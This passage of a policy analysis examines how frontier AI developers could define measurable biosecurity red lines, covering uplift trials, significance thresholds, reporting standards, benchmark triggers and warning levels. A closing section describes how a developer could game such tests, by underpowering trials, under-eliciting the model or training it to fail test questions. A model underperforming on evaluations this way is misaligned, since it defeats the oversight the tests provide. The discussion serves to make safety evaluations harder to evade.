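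Under their rule, a model provides "material uplift" if it improves at least one measure of plan quality in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. Each gain must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter the more measures a study tests. Each gain must also be at least 10% of the measure's range, which is 10 percentage points for an estimated chance of success.

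More than 500 people wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. The 67 experts who graded them did not know which plans involved the model. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Neither OpenAI's High threshold nor Anthropic's CB-1 covers radiological weapons, so a model with this result could stay below both thresholds.

The results also support keeping a comparison in the red line. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level about equally often for chemical (69%) and radiological (68%) weapons, but only the radiological plans improved enough to count. A red line based on instruction quality would have treated the two alike.

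Before wider release, the developer trained the model not to give the kinds of help the study had found and updated its content filters. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is evidence that the safeguards worked under the study's conditions. The model may still have the underlying ability, which would matter if somebody stole the model or got around the safeguards.

### Where the standard could go wrong

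Requiring uplift in both comparisons guards against false alarms but makes it easier to miss a danger. If a real effect has an 80% chance of showing up in each comparison, and the two are independent, it will show up in both only 64% of the time. For at least one kind of weapon, Gupta and colleagues found that the two kinds of uplift changed significantly in opposite directions. An attacker needs only one kind of help, so the rule could clear a model that is very good at writing plans from scratch but bad at revising them. The revisionist comparison also lacked a group that revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from four more hours of work.

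The 10% requirement is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio, which matters most when success is rare. If experts gave plans a 1% chance of success without the model and an 8% chance with it, the 7-point gain would fall short even though the chance had risen eightfold. Anthropic's planning trial of Opus 4 would easily meet the requirement, with a gain of 38 points, but the result was acceptable under Anthropic's own limit. A common standard would at least stop two developers from drawing opposite conclusions from the same result.

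The framework fixes all five parts of a red line, at least for written plans. Its actor, task and size are specific, its baseline is search without AI, and its consequence is that the developer should add safeguards and retest before broad release. With these parts filled in, a line might read:

> A model crosses the line if people with some college-level biology but no biology degree complete a named laboratory task at least 10 percentage points more often with the model than with a search engine that gives no AI answers.

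Forecasters could bet on the result of a trial if the red line used this wording, but not if it referred to "meaningful" assistance. Somebody would still have to run the trial, and it would have to involve laboratory work, which Gupta and colleagues' study did not. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success are projections. They also expect the scoring and thresholds to need recalibration as models improve, which would make multi-year forecasts harder.

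Even a trial of written plans takes a lot of labour. The participants wrote or revised about 700 plans, and experts assessed each one four to six times, or roughly 2,800 to 4,200 assessments in total. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI could do the first round of grading, with experts checking its scores.

One protocol also can't cover every actor. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users and level of expertise. State programs may gain less in relative terms because they start with more, but even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms if they have specialists and advanced laboratories. A 10-point rule written for students would not detect such a gain.

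### How much evidence should a trial need?

If a model crosses the line only when a trial finds a significant effect, a developer can stay below the line by running a small trial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* draws too much from a small trial. Reflection, which makes the Beam model, compared a few novices using Beam with a few using Kimi K3 on a written virus-reconstruction plan. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6. Reflection wrote that, because the groups were small and one result was an outlier, it could conclude only that neither model offered novices material uplift. But small groups are a reason not to draw that conclusion, and the trial also had no group working without a model.

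Vaccaro and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer. They recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers must show that the effect is smaller than a limit they set in advance. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper end of the confidence interval is 2.62, so the trial would pass such a test if the red line were a fivefold effect but fail if it were a doubling.

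They also want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. For the same reason, they want corrections for multiple measures to be lenient, and warn that the Bonferroni method Gupta and colleagues use can hide real risks. But with 20 independent measures and no correction, a model with no real effect would have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result, helpful or harmful.

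*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes a stricter view of false alarms and sets the significance level for new causal claims at 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. The disagreement affects how many people a trial needs. Suppose that 2% of novices succeed with the baseline and 10% with the model:

| Significance level | Chance of detecting the effect | People needed in each group |
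|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | About 140 |
| 5% | 95% | About 230 |
| 0.5% | 80% | About 230 |
| 0.5% | 95% | About 350 |

With the same 230 people per group, researchers can better guard against either missing a danger or raising a false alarm. Guarding against a missed danger seems more important here, provided the safeguards are affordable. The case for the stricter significance level, which guards against false alarms, would be stronger for a red line that requires a halt in development.

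*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* objects to the whole approach. It concluded, after a pilot study, that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe how AI changes people's behaviour. It also argued that regulators did not yet need a single go/no-go answer. Such descriptions are useful, as the transcripts from the laboratory trial showed. But a developer with a red line has to decide whether to apply the safeguards, and can't do that from a description without a rule for interpreting it.

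A larger trial also can't fix a poor choice of task. Researchers have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check them. They would describe each task with 18 numbers, for features such as complexity and required expertise, and use these to calculate how similar two tasks are. They would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other.

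The worked example gives a substitute task an 88% chance of being valid, but its figures are only illustrative. The same figures would still give two tasks with zero similarity a 68% chance of being a valid pair. The appendix also sets a low standard for validity, a correlation of 0.25, at which one result would explain about 6% of the variation in the other. Nobody can check the pairs that matter most, because that would mean measuring uplift on the dangerous task itself.

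### Making developers state what would change their minds

A developer could keep the current wording of its red lines and still make its decisions easier to check. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts. They ask developers to state which scores would indicate that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before testing. Developers should also say what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this beforehand with a credible outsider.

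In the paper's model answer, a fictional developer would raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions held. One condition is that novices gain at least 30 percentage points in an uplift study. Others concern benchmark scores and the judgement of an expert panel. Even readers who disagreed with the rule could tell whether the developer had followed it.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted. None met the criterion on what would have falsified the developer's conclusions. That criterion matters most for a forecaster, who can't predict a decision without knowing what would change it.

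The standard takes little effort to meet, since McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many criteria. But it covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with poor tests and a bad decision. The first version was also written for benchmarks, not uplift trials. Applying it took some judgement. Two analysts scored most evaluations separately, and the team then settled their disagreements by discussion or, in a few cases, by majority vote.

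### Testing the model before testing people

Red lines are easiest to forecast when they describe what the model itself can do. One might read "the model writes an acceptable plan in at least half its attempts at a fixed set of laboratory planning tasks". GPT-6 Astra scored 27% on one such set, so a forecaster could extrapolate from that score and those of earlier models. OpenAI's Tier 3 for cyberattacks is already a line of this kind. In biology, where a person still has to do much of the work, crossing such a line would be a reason to study how much the model helps people, but it wouldn't prove uplift.

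The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence. Developers first compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of older models, which takes days. If the model is close to a threshold, they test whether it can remove particular obstacles, which takes a few days to a couple of weeks. The most realistic assessments simulate large parts of an attack, often with and without the model, and are extremely resource-intensive. The Forum suggests that developers might run these periodically to assess the risk from AI in general, instead of running them for every release.

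Many developers may also decide in advance how large an improvement leads to fuller testing. An example from Reed and colleagues shows that such a trigger must specify the exact form of the test. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which a model picks one answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio used its recommended version, in which a model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A trigger set at a five-point improvement would have led to further testing under SecureBio's format but not under OpenAI's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for an even vaguer trigger, because its framework lists categories of benchmarks but not the specific benchmarks or the scores that would indicate high risk.

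This wording specifies the task, the size and the consequence, but leaves out the actor and the baseline. Some researchers want experts to supply what is missing. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes building benchmarks from tasks whose real-world meaning experts have determined in advance, and pairing each danger score with a required level of protection. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how a given benchmark score would change factors such as the chance that each part of an attack succeeds, and a simulation combines their estimates into a range for the overall risk.

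If this worked, forecasters could use benchmark trends to predict when a comparative red line will be crossed, without running a new trial each time. The main weakness is that the experts' estimates can be wrong. Virologists, for example, greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial. Researchers would need to correct the estimates with trial results, so the method could reduce the number of trials but not eliminate them.

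Tests of single models also miss what people can do with several together. The Forum points out that an attacker could combine a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at details, even if neither passes the test alone.

### Warning levels below the line

A developer could also add a lower level at which it starts preparing safeguards. Several frameworks already have tiers. Microsoft's Medium level, for example, covers a model that gives an existing expert "some assistance" with a known threat. But a lower level worded this way is no easier to measure than the red line above it, because "some" is as vague as "meaningful". The developer also has to make two comparisons instead of one.

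A warning level is more useful if it is a score or another quantity that developers already track, but it is hard to decide how far below the line to put it. If effective computing power grows ninefold in a normal year, as in Anthropic's example, the sixfold gap in its 2023 policy gives about ten months' warning (log 6 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.82 years). If progress doubles in speed, the warning shrinks to about five months. A gap that was wide enough when a developer wrote its policy may therefore be too narrow later. Developers would do better to state the warning in months and recalculate the score as progress speeds up.

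McCaslin and colleagues suggest a way to do this that takes little effort. They ask developers to predict how much a model's performance could improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways of using it, or over 12 to 24 months if its weights will be public. Developers should also estimate when one of their models might reach the next threshold. If developers published these predictions with every release, outsiders could check their accuracy within a few years.

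Warning levels make a late response less likely, but they do not change what the red line means. Their main drawback is that developers may build safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, a risk Anthropic accepted with ASL-3.

### Requiring an argument instead of a number

Anthropic and Google DeepMind already ask for a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum similarly accepts that any method may be valid if it rigorously connects evidence with conclusions about safety.

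The approach is most attractive where a trial is impossible, as with CB-2, Anthropic's line for models that can replace scarce specialists in work on novel weapons. An argument can also cover safeguards, the number of likely attackers and the difficulty of getting materials, which a trial of novices leaves out.

But a developer required to make an argument wouldn't have to specify any of the five parts. A good argument would specify them all, but the requirement could also be met by a poor one that left them as vague as the current lines do. This option is also the hardest to forecast, because the forecaster has to predict what will persuade the people who approve the argument. The developer could reduce both problems by registering in advance what evidence would defeat the argument. It could still weigh different kinds of evidence, but could no longer decide afterwards that an awkward result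 didn't matter.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Parts it fixes | Left to judgement | Can benchmark trends forecast it? | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current comparative wording | Actor and task, loosely; sometimes the baseline | Size of help; which tests to use | Poorly | Cheap to write; a laboratory trial can cost about $2 million |
| Standard trial | All five | Choice of substitute task; experts' grades | Only after several trials have linked scores to uplift | Months; hundreds of participants |
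| Reporting standard | None, but it exposes the size the developer has in mind | Quality of the tests; the decision itself | Indirectly, through published scores and predictions | A few sentences for many criteria |
| Test of the model as a trigger | Task, size and consequence | Whether the ability would help real people | Yes | Days to a couple of weeks, once the test exists |
| Warning level | Consequence; size if it is a score | Distance from the line | Yes, if it is a score | The test, plus safeguards built early |
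| Reasoned argument | None by itself | Nearly everything | Poorly | Time of staff and reviewers, plus any trials they want |

Red lines are easiest to forecast when their wording leaves out the people they are about. This omission matters less if developers also run trials. A developer could use a score to decide when to run a standard trial, then explain in its argument what the result means for the release.

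### Would a precise line invite cheating?

Once a red line is set as a number, a developer can aim to score just below it. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. An AI developer could recruit too few participants, give them too little time, or make little effort to draw out the model's full abilities. It could also train the model to do badly on the test's questions.

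This can be hard to distinguish from honest safety work. The developer in Gupta and colleagues' study trained its model against the kinds of help the study had found. That training may have removed the danger in general, or only the form it took in the study. A retest with new scenarios would be better evidence of which happened than one that reused the old scenarios.

The main reply is that a vague line is even easier to evade. A developer can leave its model and its test unchanged, look at the results, and decide that the uplift was not "significant". Precision also makes cheating easier to prove. Engineers could expose Volkswagen because they could compare what its cars emitted on ordinary roads with a legal limit.

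A precise test can also be made harder to game. An outside body could run it, hold some tasks in reserve and replace them regularly. A developer could treat a low score as one piece of evidence and keep investigating a model that scores just below the threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that registering the rules in advance may sometimes be undesirable, because evaluators often discover flaws in a design only while using it. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers change a registered interpretation if they openly acknowledge the change, which seems better than not registering one. Readers can judge the lowered pass mark in the laboratory trial, for example, because Hong and colleagues disclosed it.

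Secrecy is harder to reconcile with outside checks. Reserved questions stay useful only while developers can't see them, and some biological questions are too dangerous to publish at all. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in its report. Readers would still have to trust someone, but not only the company that wants to release the model.
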